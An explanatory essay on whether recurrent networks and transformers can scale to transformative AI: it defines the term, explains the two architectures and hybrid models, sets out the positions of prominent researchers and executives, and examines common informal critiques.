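# Whether recurrent neural networks and transformers can scale to transformative AI, and what evidence would settle it

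## What are the two architectures, and what would it mean for them to scale to transformative AI?

Recurrent neural networks and transformers are the two main neural network designs for sequences such as text, speech or computer code. A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training repeatedly adjusts to reduce the network's errors on examples. The architecture is the fixed plan for which numbers the network multiplies together and in what order. Engineers can change a network's size, training data or training goal without changing its architecture. Recurrent networks were the leading architecture for language until about 2017. Transformers then displaced them, and most well-known language models since then, including OpenAI's GPT series, are transformers.

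Some researchers expect that more computing power, data and training will be enough for recurrent neural networks and transformers to produce AI that transforms the economy, while others expect the field to need a different design first. People on both sides often use "transformative" and "scale" in different senses, so much of the dispute is about definitions.

### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed one that AI can meet in any of three ways. First, AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology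 that then drives such a transition. Second, they could do the work that accounts for most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of total wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. Third, an AI technology could drive the transition itself; he gave surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples.

Transformative AI is a looser target than human-level AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the definition Karnofsky cites, could perform any intellectual task that a human can. A transformative system might be very bad at many of these tasks. It would still count if it could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did.

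Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, later quantified the idea in an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. She took it to mean growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Annual growth would rise from a bit under 3% to about 32%. Filan pointed out that this definition doesn't specify what the program looks like or does. Cotra replied that this was deliberate, though it made the definition less concrete. The omission is useful for a question about architectures because the definition doesn't favour any design in advance.

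Definitions of transformative AI vary. Karnofsky himself, in a later post on his blog Cold Takes, described AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future" and focused on systems that automate scientific and technological work. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* objects that some writers apply the term to changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, while others reserve it for something like the industrial revolution. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a language model and still disagree on whether it is transformative. The stricter definition makes the architecture question interesting.

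### One step of a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it updates a list of numbers, its state. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, give the general form:

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the token that arrives at step t, turned into numbers, sₜ₋₁ is the state from the step before, and f is the function that training has to find. In the simplest classical version, f multiplies the old state by one matrix of weights and the new token by another, adds the results and squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1:

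sₜ = tanh(W sₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

W and U stay the same at every step. Another matrix turns the state into a probability for each possible next token. When the network reaches token 1,001, anything it can still use from the first thousand tokens must be stored in s₁₀₀₀, a list whose length stays the same however much text the network has read.

Language models of both kinds learn mainly by next-token prediction. The network receives real text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The training algorithm then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

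A plain recurrent network has difficulty learning how a word depends on much earlier text. If it gets a word wrong because of something a hundred tokens earlier, the correction has to pass back through a hundred updates, each of which multiplies it by some factor. If that factor is 0.9, less than 0.003% of the correction arrives, and the network learns almost nothing about the distant cause.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, addressed this decay with a network now known by its initials, LSTM. It adds a memory cell whose contents carry over from step to step by addition. In the form that became standard:

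new cell = (forget gate × old cell) + (input gate × new content)

The gates are small units that output numbers between 0 and 1. When the forget gate is at 1 and the input gate is at 0, the cell's contents pass through a step unchanged, and so does the correction sent back during training. (The forget gate was added later; in the 1997 version, the old contents always carried over in full.) An output gate controls how much of the cell's contents reaches the rest of the network. Willamette University's *Long Short-Term Memory*, written for students, explains that this design lets a network remember an important event for an arbitrarily long time. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that the LSTM bridged gaps of more than 1,000 steps on artificial tasks that earlier recurrent networks had never solved.

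### One step of attention

A transformer has no running state of this kind. In each layer, every position computes three lists of numbers from its token: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what the position needs, the key describes what it has to offer, and the value is the content on offer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, combine them like this:

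Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

For a position with three tokens available to it, the layer multiplies the position's query by each token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get one score per token. It then divides each score by the square root of dₖ, the number of entries in a key. In the original transformer dₖ is 64, so scores of 16, 0 and 0 would become 2, 0 and 0. The softmax raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides by the total, which gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The output is the weighted sum of the three tokens' values, so it consists mostly of the first token's value.

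Dividing by √dₖ keeps training going. Without it, the scores would stay at 16, 0 and 0, and the first attention weight would be within a millionth of 1. A small change in the network's weights would then barely change the output, leaving training with almost no signal for how to adjust them.

Each transformer layer runs several attention computations in parallel (eight "heads" in the original), then passes each position separately through a small ordinary neural network. Attention by itself ignores order, so the model adds a code to each token marking its position. In a model that generates text, a mask sets the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so that no position can use the tokens it is supposed to predict.

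### Why transformers displaced the LSTM

Training text is already complete, and that mask keeps each position from seeing what follows, so a transformer can compute its predictions for every position in a passage at once. A classical recurrent network can't do this, because it needs sₜ₋₁ before it can compute sₜ. Vaswani and colleagues put the minimum number of sequential operations per layer at order n for recurrence, where n is the length of the text, and at a constant for attention. Graphics chips are fast because they do thousands of operations in parallel, so this difference determines how much training a given budget buys.

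The transformer's other advantage is that attention connects distant tokens in one step. In a recurrent layer, a signal between two tokens 500 places apart passes through 500 updates, which makes the connection between them harder to learn. The LSTM's gates reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

The first results were in translation. The smaller of the two 2017 transformers scored 27.3 on English to German on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. GNMT, Google's LSTM-based translation system, scored 24.6 after refinement with reinforcement learning, and took about seven times as many arithmetic operations to train. This comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, but the margin was wide enough to shift the field towards transformers. Later experiments directly measured the gap between LSTMs and transformers on language modelling.

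Another advantage of attention in 2017 was that it took less computation than recurrence, but this has since reversed as inputs have grown longer. The computation in an attention layer grows with n²d, where n is the number of tokens and d is the width of the network, while that in a recurrent layer grows with nd². Attention therefore takes less computation when n is smaller than d. A recurrent layer takes about 17 times as much computation as an attention layer for a 30-token sentence and a width of 512, but only an eighth as much for 32,768 tokens and a width of 4,096. These figures include only the leading terms, and actual running time depends on the hardware, but they partly explain why recurrence came back once people wanted models that could process whole books and code bases.

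### Linear RNNs and hybrids

It came back in a form that can train in parallel. The obstacle in the classical network is the squashing function: the update has to know the old state before it can squash it. A linear RNN leaves that function out, so that each step only multiplies the old state by a matrix A and adds a matrix B, both computed from the incoming tokens alone. Two such steps in a row then amount to a single step of the same kind:

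(S A₁ + B₁) A₂ + B₂ = S (A₁A₂) + (B₁A₂ + B₂)

So a computer can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. For 32,768 tokens, this takes 15 rounds instead of 32,768 sequential steps.

Gated DeltaNet is a current example. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, use this version of it:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ αₜ (I − 2βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

yₜ = Sₜqₜ

The queries, keys and values (q, k and v) are the same sort of thing as in attention. The state S is now a matrix that works as a small lookup table: multiply it by a key, and out comes the value stored under that key, more or less. αₜ and βₜ are numbers between 0 and 1. The first fades the whole table a little at each step, and the second controls what happens to the old entry under the new key. Keys have length 1 here, so multiplying the updated table by kₜ gives

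Sₜkₜ = αₜ(1 − 2βₜ) Sₜ₋₁kₜ + vₜ

When βₜ is one half, the layer replaces the old entry with the new value. When βₜ is near 0, it adds the new value to the old one. When βₜ is above one half, it keeps the old entry but flips its sign, which enlarges the set of problems the layer can solve.

Hybrid models mix recurrent and attention layers. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, repeats a pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. Other hybrids include Nvidia's Nemotron-H and the Chinese models Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear. It is a matter of taste whether a network with attention in a quarter of its layers is still a transformer, so anyone who bets for or against transformers should say how they would count such a model.

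### What each design keeps

The basic exchange between the designs concerns memory. When a transformer generates text, it keeps the key and value of every earlier token in every layer. A recurrent layer keeps only its state. Merrill and colleagues calculate the size of both for one layer, at an input of about 32,000 tokens and two bytes per number:

| Type of layer | Memory per layer | Grows with the input? |
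|---|---|---|
| Full multi-head attention | 512 MiB | Yes |
| Grouped-query attention (heads share keys and values) | 128 MiB | Yes |
| Sliding-window attention (last 4,096 tokens only) | 16 MiB | Only up to 4,096 tokens |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.05 MiB | No |

In full attention, each of the 32 heads stores a 128-number key and a 128-number value for every token. That is 8,192 numbers, or 16 KiB, per token, so 32,768 tokens take 512 MiB. The recurrent layer has 30 heads, each with a table of 192 by 96 numbers, which comes to about 1.05 MiB. Attention uses less memory only for the first 67 tokens. At 32,768 tokens it uses 485 times as much, and at four times that length it needs 2 GiB while the recurrent layer still needs 1.05 MiB.

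The factor of 485 somewhat overstates the advantage of recurrence. In Olmo Hybrid, Gated DeltaNet replaced sliding-window layers, and the saving relative to those is about fifteenfold.

A recurrent network's smaller memory can't hold everything. Each recurrent head uses keys of 96 numbers, and at most 96 such keys can be independent of one another, so a head can return at most 96 arbitrary values exactly. Beyond that, entries interfere with one another. Suppose a contract gives an account number on its first page and a question about it comes 60 pages later. A transformer still has the keys and values for those digits, but a recurrent network has them only if it kept them before anything marked them as important. Mozer and colleagues say that a transformer retains its whole history and often postpones selecting what matters, while a recurrent network filters information as it arrives. Merrill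 and colleagues likewise attribute recurrent models' trouble with copying and recall to the bounded size of their state.

Other tasks favour the small state. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of three cups and swaps cups 200 times. A recurrent network can store only the ball's current position and update it after each swap. A transformer stores all 200 swaps but has to work out their combined effect within a fixed number of layers. Theorists have proved limits on what either design can compute under such conditions.

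### What developers add on top

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, only to predict the next token. After seeing a few examples in its input, the model could translate, unscramble anagrams and do some arithmetic, although it wasn't trained specifically for those tasks. Developers have since added more training stages and more equipment.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This trains the model to succeed at the task rather than to resemble existing text. In chain of thought, the model writes intermediate text and reads it back before it answers. Information within a transformer moves only upward through the layers, but the written text carries a result from the top layer back to the input, so it serves partly as a recurrent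 state. Mozer and colleagues accept that this gets around the depth limit, but they call it a "cop out" for inferences that people make without thinking, such as which sense of the word "bank" a sentence intends. Tools (a calculator, a search engine, a program that runs code) and external memory, such as files the model can write and reopen, extend the system further. None of these additions changes how the layers are arranged.

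### Three readings of "scale to"

With all this in place, the claim that transformers will scale to transformative AI can mean at least three things:

1. The same architecture gets there with more compute and data and no other change.
2. The same architecture gets there once developers add reinforcement learning, chain of thought, tools and external memory.
3. Systems built on this architecture do the research that finds a successor, and the successor gets there.

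The first reading is close to the view Gwern Branwen defended after GPT-3. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen (2020) argued that intelligence is simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a scale that was then out of reach. He called GPT-3's architecture obsolete and suggested that at sufficient scale one might not need complicated attention mechanisms at all. On his view the choice of architecture matters fairly little, so his argument does not really favor transformers.

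Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train one transformative model with 2020 methods. Her estimates based on the size of the human brain ranged from roughly 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, so even the low end is about 30 million times more. Her full forecasting model spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. She told Filan that the brain-sized model might have a totally different architecture, and she expected methods to keep improving, so her figures don't predict what a transformer would need.

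The second reading is a weaker claim than the first. If plain scaling is enough, scaling with additions should be too, but the reverse doesn't follow. The second reading is also closest to what AI companies now build, so an argument that refutes only the first has little bearing on their systems.

The third reading does not depend on the other two, so a person can answer no to the first and yes to the third. For example, someone might believe that transformative AI needs a system that picks up unfamiliar skills from little experience, as people do, and that a transformer won't acquire that ability however large it gets. They might also believe that inventing a better learning algorithm is mostly a matter of writing code, running experiments and comparing scores, which a transformer can do without that ability. This person would expect plain scaling to fail but still expect transformers to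 lead to transformative AI, possibly soon.

Cotra (2022) came near this position in *Two-Year Update on My Personal AI Timelines*. She had seen little evidence of machine learning reaching human-like sample efficiency cheaply, but she shortened her timelines anyway because she had come to think that the first transformative models might not need it. Automating most machine learning research work could be enough. For example, if the field needs ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that speed up the field tenfold would cut that to one. Inefficiently trained coding models would then probably speed up the research before systems that learn new skills efficiently arrived. She did not claim that scaling alone must fail, only that transformative AI could arrive without it succeeding.

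The third belief is the weak point, and replies to Cotra's post challenged it. One argued that compute, more than human labour, limits much of AI research, so automating the labour would speed it up less than she assumed. Another granted that machines could search through small tweaks to existing methods, but doubted that such a search would find a new and much more efficient learning algorithm. Finding one might be more like ordinary science, where the space to search is far less clear. If so, the research requires the ability that the transformer lacks, and the third reading fails along with the first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a related uncertainty about which of two effects is stronger. Better AI speeds up AI research, but later improvements take more effort because the easy ones are made first.

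Under the first of Karnofsky's three routes, an AI that could do all the scientists' work in developing the decisive technology is itself transformative. If a transformer could design its successor with no human help, and the successor then changed the world, the transformer would count as transformative, but if people did an essential part of the design work, only the successor would. Two forecasters who expect the same events could therefore give opposite answers on whether transformers are transformative, and they should agree on how to count such cases before they bet.

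### Claims about architecture and claims about everything else

Many arguments against large language models are about something other than their architecture. The term combines an architecture (the transformer), a training objective (predicting the next token) and a kind of data (text). Someone who says language models will never be transformative may mean that scaling up this combination won't produce transformative AI, that no transformer will, however it is trained, or that no model trained on language will, whatever its architecture. If a much larger language model proved disappointing, that would be strong evidence for the first claim and much weaker evidence for the other two.

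We can test whether a complaint about a model concerns its architecture by imagining one part changed and the rest kept the same. The complaint that a model only predicts the next word concerns the objective, because an LSTM trained on the same text would have the same fault, while a transformer trained by reinforcement learning to win a game would not. The complaint that a model has only ever seen text concerns the data, and researchers had already trained transformers on images by 2020. The complaint that a model has no body and has never acted in the world concerns embodiment, and either architecture can control a body. Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand, ran on a recurrent network trained in many randomised simulations. But the complaint that a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers does concern architecture, since it holds whatever the data and the objective.

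Some abilities depend more on training than on architecture. Branwen quotes the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick, whose group found that networks trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks began to learn how to learn. According to Botvinick, this happened regardless of the specific architecture, as long as the system had a memory and training shaped how it used that memory. LSTMs and transformers both meet these conditions.

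Other complaints are harder to sort this way. One is that language models don't learn lastingly from new experience. The training procedure may be responsible, since models of both kinds normally stop changing their weights once training ends, but the architecture would also matter if one design tolerated continued training much better than another, as it might. Another complaint is that large models need far more text to learn language than people do. The cause could be the architecture, the training objective, or a text model's lack of the years of sight and touch that a child has. Only experiments that vary one of these factors and hold the others fixed can identify the cause.

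## Who expects them to be enough, and who does not?

Gwern Branwen and Yann LeCun hold two of the best-known positions, at opposite ends of the range. Branwen argued in 2020 that almost any neural network would work with enough compute and data, while LeCun has reportedly raised a billion dollars to build something other than a language model. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind are in between, and keep scaling up transformers while looking for something new. Most of them talk about AGI or human-level AI, which are harder to reach than transformative AI, so someone who denies that transformers will reach AGI may still expect them to transform the economy.

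### Those who expect scaling to be enough

*The Scaling Hypothesis* describes a strong version of the hypothesis, which Branwen favoured, and a weak one, which he attributed to DeepMind. On the strong version, researchers need only one architecture, such as self-attention, that they can apply fairly uniformly and make bigger, and larger networks will develop more sophisticated behaviour because that is the easiest way to do well on all their training data. On the weak version, researchers still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece, much as if they were copying the modules of a mammal's brain, but each piece will scale once they have it.

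Branwen's argument for the strong version starts from the loss, measured in bits per character. (One bit is the loss from guessing a fair coin flip.) A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits for each character. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning words and which of them go together brings it below 3. People score about 0.7. Branwen put the remaining gap between models and people at more than 0.4 bits, and argued that closing it would require everything we normally call understanding. For example, guessing at random between "he" and "she", instead of always choosing correctly, raises the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. So a tiny improvement in loss can reflect a real gain in comprehension, and a model that predicted text as well as a person could take over any job that consists of writing text.

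Branwen admits that he had never found this argument convincing. It shows that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but not that training would ever reach that loss. Training might need more text than exists, or abstraction might require an entirely different architecture. GPT-3 changed his mind. He thought even recurrent networks would probably have worked, since the transformer's advantage seemed to him mostly efficiency. He also wondered whether people would soon be discussing far larger transformers inside agents that learn thousands of tasks, such as coding, by reinforcement learning. An editor's note from October 2025 adds, "Roughly, yes."

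That kind of system belongs to the second reading of "scale to", in which developers keep the architecture and add other training and tools. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended this reading in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei*). He said he still holds the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever new methods matter little. He listed seven things that do matter: compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and two items related to numerical stability. He didn't include the choice of architecture. He also said that reinforcement learning now scales as next-token prediction does, on a wide variety of tasks as well as on mathematics contests.

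Amodei's target is a "country of geniuses in a data center", which would easily count as transformative. He put the chance of reaching it within ten years at 90%, and had a hunch, with about even odds, that it would take one to three years. His main technical doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

He accepts that the models learn differently from people and need far more data, trillions of tokens. He called this a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter. His tentative explanation is that a model starts from random weights, so its training has to do part of what evolution did for the human brain. After training, the model can still learn from its input, and a million tokens of input is days or weeks of reading for a person.

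Patel objected that human employees get better over months on the job, and that he has no comparable way to help a model improve. Amodei answered that broad training plus learning from the input "may just be enough". He said Anthropic was also working on learning that lasts, with a good chance of success within a year or two. He estimated that coding models were speeding up work by perhaps 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier, and expected this speedup to build on itself. This is an early form of the third reading, in which present systems help to build their successors.

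### Those who expect to need another discovery or two

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks that "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed" for AGI. In John D. Cook's *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, a short collection of such remarks, he also describes DeepMind's effort as half scaling and half innovation, because he bets that both will be needed. This is close to the weak hypothesis that Branwen attributed to DeepMind in 2020, but with a much shorter list of things to invent. Hassabis doesn't specify the innovations in these remarks. The second reading would still hold if they were new ways to train a transformer, but not if they included a new architecture. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is more agnostic in the same collection: "it's hard to know what we need."

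In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that the next big breakthrough would come when AI systems gain "infinite, perfect memory", The Independent reported. In March 2026, however, he told students he bet that another architecture was still waiting to be found, one that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, points out that this bet came from the head of the company most invested in the transformer.

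In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus interpreted the bet as a retreat from Altman's claim, fourteen months earlier, that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But the remark doesn't imply a retreat, because a much better architecture could exist even if the present one would also reach AGI, more slowly or at greater cost. Branwen describes the step from LSTMs to transformers as mainly this kind of efficiency gain. Altman also suggested using AI to look for the breakthrough, so his bet fits the third reading better than it fits a rejection of all three.

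### Those who expect to need a different system

*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, acknowledges that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The sceptics it describes are all convinced that human minds have some basic ingredient that a transformer trained on text can't recreate, but they disagree about what that ingredient is.

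LeCun, who built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s and was later Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the missing piece is a model of the world. He told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that making large language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, according to Fortune (2025). He repeated the point in July 2026 at a conference in Paris, where he was promoting his new company, AMI. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports him saying that language models are useful and good with sequences of symbols, but that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

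A world model, in this sense, learns how the world works by observing it and predicts the results of actions. LeCun's design for one is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. While a language model predicts the next piece of raw data, JEPA predicts an abstract summary of the data that leaves out detail. Shown a cup falling off a table, it would need to predict that the cup will break, but not where each splinter will land. A robot using one version, V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it hadn't seen before. LeCun wants to pair JEPA with a second system that acts and learns from the consequences.

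JEPA differs from a language model mostly in its objective and data, despite having "architecture" in its name. Engineers could train a transformer to predict summaries of video. Apart from his argument that a language model's errors compound as it writes, LeCun's case is therefore mostly against the first reading, particularly against training on text, and is much weaker against transformers.

In 2020, Branwen named Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, alongside Amodei as someone who took the scaling hypothesis seriously. Sutskever now says, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that an age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". According to John D. Cook, he doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Sutskever is concerned that models generalise poorly, meaning that they struggle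 to apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. A better training method might fix this without a new architecture, so he too rejects the first reading more clearly than the second.

Richard Sutton, who with Andrew Barto described one of the central algorithms of reinforcement learning in the 1980s, doesn't belong clearly to either camp. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods with a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge. Amodei regards its message as basically the same as his own, but Sutton doesn't think language models are the way to apply it. Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, paraphrases his objection as saying that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data, compute and custom-built exercises to learn how to use Excel or a web browser, and that developers who have to train in such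 skills are scaling the wrong thing. Patel warns that Sutton might not put it this way.

On this view, the missing piece is an algorithm that learns from experience as it goes. An LSTM that went through the same training would lack it too, so the objection is more about learning than architecture. Amodei replied that the reinforcement learning tasks aren't meant to cover every skill. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of fiction and it generalised badly, while GPT-2 learned from text across the web and generalised much better. He expects a similar improvement as the range of reinforcement learning tasks widens.

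François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize and the creator of a well-known test of abstract reasoning, has said that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted this as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models. The remark implies that scaling up language models isn't the direct route to AGI, since concentrating research on the direct route wouldn't have delayed the field by years, but Chollet doesn't name a replacement in it.

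Marcus has argued since he started his newsletter that scaling won't lead to AGI and that researchers should look for new architectures, though his post on Altman doesn't describe one. He says Hassabis, Sutskever and LeCun have given up on pure scaling. That is fair on the first reading, but their remedies have little in common, and Hassabis still puts half of DeepMind's effort into scaling.

### The AAAI survey

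A widely reported survey suggests that most researchers are sceptical. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community, and 475 people took part (AAAI, 2025). Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Asked about "scaling up current approaches", 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

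The phrase doesn't specify what counts as current. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described the question as being about scaling up large language models, while TechSpot described it as being about adding computing power and data to current models. A respondent who read it TechSpot's way could have answered "very unlikely" and still expected transformers to succeed with more reinforcement learning, written reasoning and tools. Another might have counted all of those as current approaches and doubted them too. The question also doesn't separate architecture from training, or cover whether present systems could help invent a successor.

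It is also unclear how many people the 76% represents. Press reports apply it to all 475 participants, but participants chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on embodied AI, and the report warns that the embodied AI group was self-selected. The answers also date from before March 2025, so they don't reflect systems released since.

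Some respondents probably thought the missing piece was symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules and logic. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought such methods would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. Francesca Rossi of IBM, who led the panel as AAAI's president, takes a similar view. Brodsky quotes her example in *Beyond big models*, in which a language model proposes an answer and a symbolic program checks whether it makes logical sense. This arrangement keeps the transformer and gives it a tool, so even Rossi's proposal is compatible with the second reading.

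### Who gains from which answer

Most of these people have money or a reputation at stake. By Amodei's account, Anthropic's yearly revenue grew from $100 million in 2023 to $9–10 billion in 2025. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the company as struggling to balance its founding mission with commercial pressure. Fortune observes that predictions of imminent AGI help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on hardware and energy.

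Amodei has spent Anthropic's money more cautiously than one might expect from his forecasts. He told Patel that if he bought a trillion dollars of compute a year for 2027 and revenue was only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. He said he was cautious because he was unsure how soon customers would pay, and that he was much more confident about the technology.

The doubters also have interests at stake. LeCun's investors have bet a reported $1 billion that language models will fall short, and Sutskever founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence, after leaving OpenAI. IBM is researching the kind of hybrid that Rossi recommends. AAAI notes that scale and cost keep the leading models out of universities, so academics would also gain if scale mattered less.

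### What each of them thinks is missing

| Holder | Missing piece | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Branwen (2020) | More compute and more varied data | Data and compute |
| Amodei | Perhaps nothing; possibly lasting learning on the job | Learning after training |
| Hassabis | One or two big innovations | Unspecified |
| Altman | A successor to the transformer; perfect memory | Architecture; possibly learning after training |
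| LeCun | World models that learn from observation and action | Mainly objective and data |
| Sutskever | Better generalisation | Unspecified; training or architecture |
| Sutton, in Patel's paraphrase | A core algorithm for learning from experience | Objective and learning after training |
| Chollet | Unspecified; less concentration on language models | Unspecified |
| Marcus | New architectures | Architecture |
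| Rossi | Structured, rule-based reasoning | Architecture, or a tool added to the present one |

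## How much do informal critiques show?

Much of this dispute takes place in interviews, slides and blog posts, through one-sentence arguments such as that the models make silly mistakes, that they only predict the next word, or that the brain doesn't work like that. Most of these arguments depend on an unstated premise, which is usually the point in dispute. One way to test them is to apply the same reasoning to people, because an argument that would also prove humans can't do science must contain a mistake.

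### "It fails at X, so it can't scale"

In full, this argument has three premises: today's model fails at X, transformative AI requires X, and the cause of the failure will persist in a much larger model.

The failures that informal critiques cite are usually easy to check. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical essay from when GPT-3 was the standard example, reports that GPT-3 answered "four" when asked how many eyes a horse has. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) staged a debate between an invented sceptic and an invented believer. The sceptic complains that a model trained on the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input can know who Tom Cruise's mother is and still not know who her son is.

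It is hard to judge whether transformative AI needs a particular ability. Chess programs came to beat strong players by searching through sequences of moves, though many people had assumed they would need concepts such as "controlling the centre". Critics of GPT-3 noticed that it could play passable chess but couldn't get through a small maze described in words, and concluded that it had memorised its chess. But plenty of people who can play chess couldn't fold a protein if someone read them the rules, and nobody concludes that they memorised their chess. The maze failure does suggest that GPT-3 had no general search procedure it could apply to any problem, but it doesn't show whether a larger model would have one.

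The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that the failure will persist. One way to support that claim is to name a mechanism that doesn't change with size. Theorists can prove things from the fact that a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, but not from the horse example. Without a mechanism, the next best thing is to test several sizes of the same model and see whether the failure shrinks.

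### "It only predicts the next word"

Sceptics argue that training on next-word prediction rewards a language model for text that looks like the internet, and that running a company or making a scientific discovery is a different task. Defenders answer that the internet contains the writing of people who reason, form hypotheses and analyse data, so the simplest program that predicts their writing well would have to do these things too. Sceptics reply that training doesn't find the simplest program, and might instead find a huge collection of shallow rules of thumb. Nobody expects a lookup table of existing text to do science, even though it would predict text better and better as it grew.

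The defender then applies the test about people. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating and having children, which isn't physics either, yet some of their descendants became physicists. The sceptic can reply that evolution rewarded every other animal for the same things, and none of them does physics.

Neither side wins this exchange, but it narrows the question to how quickly a particular learner turns data into ability, which can't be learned by examining the training objective. The lookup table example shows that improving with more data isn't enough, because the improvement also has to come with an amount of data and compute that someone could obtain. The animal example shows that the same reward can produce very different abilities in different learners. The word "only" is also out of date for models that developers have trained further by reinforcement learning.

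Patel's sceptic points out that language models already beat people at predicting the next token, a level of skill that Branwen had thought would be enough for any job that consists of writing. If models passed people on this measure years ago without taking over those jobs, the level needed must be higher, and nobody knows how much higher.

### "It only interpolates"

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* gives a fuller version of a related complaint, that deep learning interpolates between its training examples and never learns the rule behind them. On this view, a network trained on points from y = x² will never learn that equation, however many parameters and data points it has.

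The complaint that networks can't work outside the range of their training examples is about right for an ordinary network that learns to turn x into y from examples between −3 and 3. Its answer for x = 10 will probably be far off. However, a language model given the same points as text can write down the formula and use it to get 100. Perhaps the model is still interpolating between pieces of mathematical writing, but the formula works outside the original range.

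The word "interpolation" is also too loosely defined. When GPT-2 wrote an impressive continuation of Allen Ginsberg's "Moloch", the essay suggested classing it as interpolation within the space of Moloch-like sentences. If every success can be called interpolation after the fact, the theory doesn't rule anything out.

The essay is stronger when it discusses experiments. It acknowledges that small transformers sometimes learn an arithmetic operation exactly, jumping to perfect accuracy after a long period of training (researchers call this grokking). It predicts that this will be rare, and cites an experiment by Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. They built an image-processing network just large enough to represent the rules and trained it on over a million examples, but it failed to learn them. This is good evidence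 that training can fail to find a rule that a network is able to represent. However, networks with several times as many weights as necessary did better, so the experiment also gives some support to making networks bigger.

### "Brains do it differently"

The best version of this argument comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who was writing about human minds. Anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a red block on a blue one. People can also have thoughts nobody has had before, such as that there are no elephants on Jupiter. Fodor concluded that thought must have parts that combine by rules, as a language does. Sceptics add that neural networks instead store smooth patterns of numbers, so they should hit a limit.

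But brains are made of neurons, whose firing doesn't look much like a grammar either. If a brain can build rule-like thought from neurons, the material can't be the obstacle. A sceptic can reasonably reply that a brain probably doesn't learn by the same method as an artificial network, and that the learning method affects which representations appear. The question is then what training finds, rather than what a network is made of, and answering it takes experiments.

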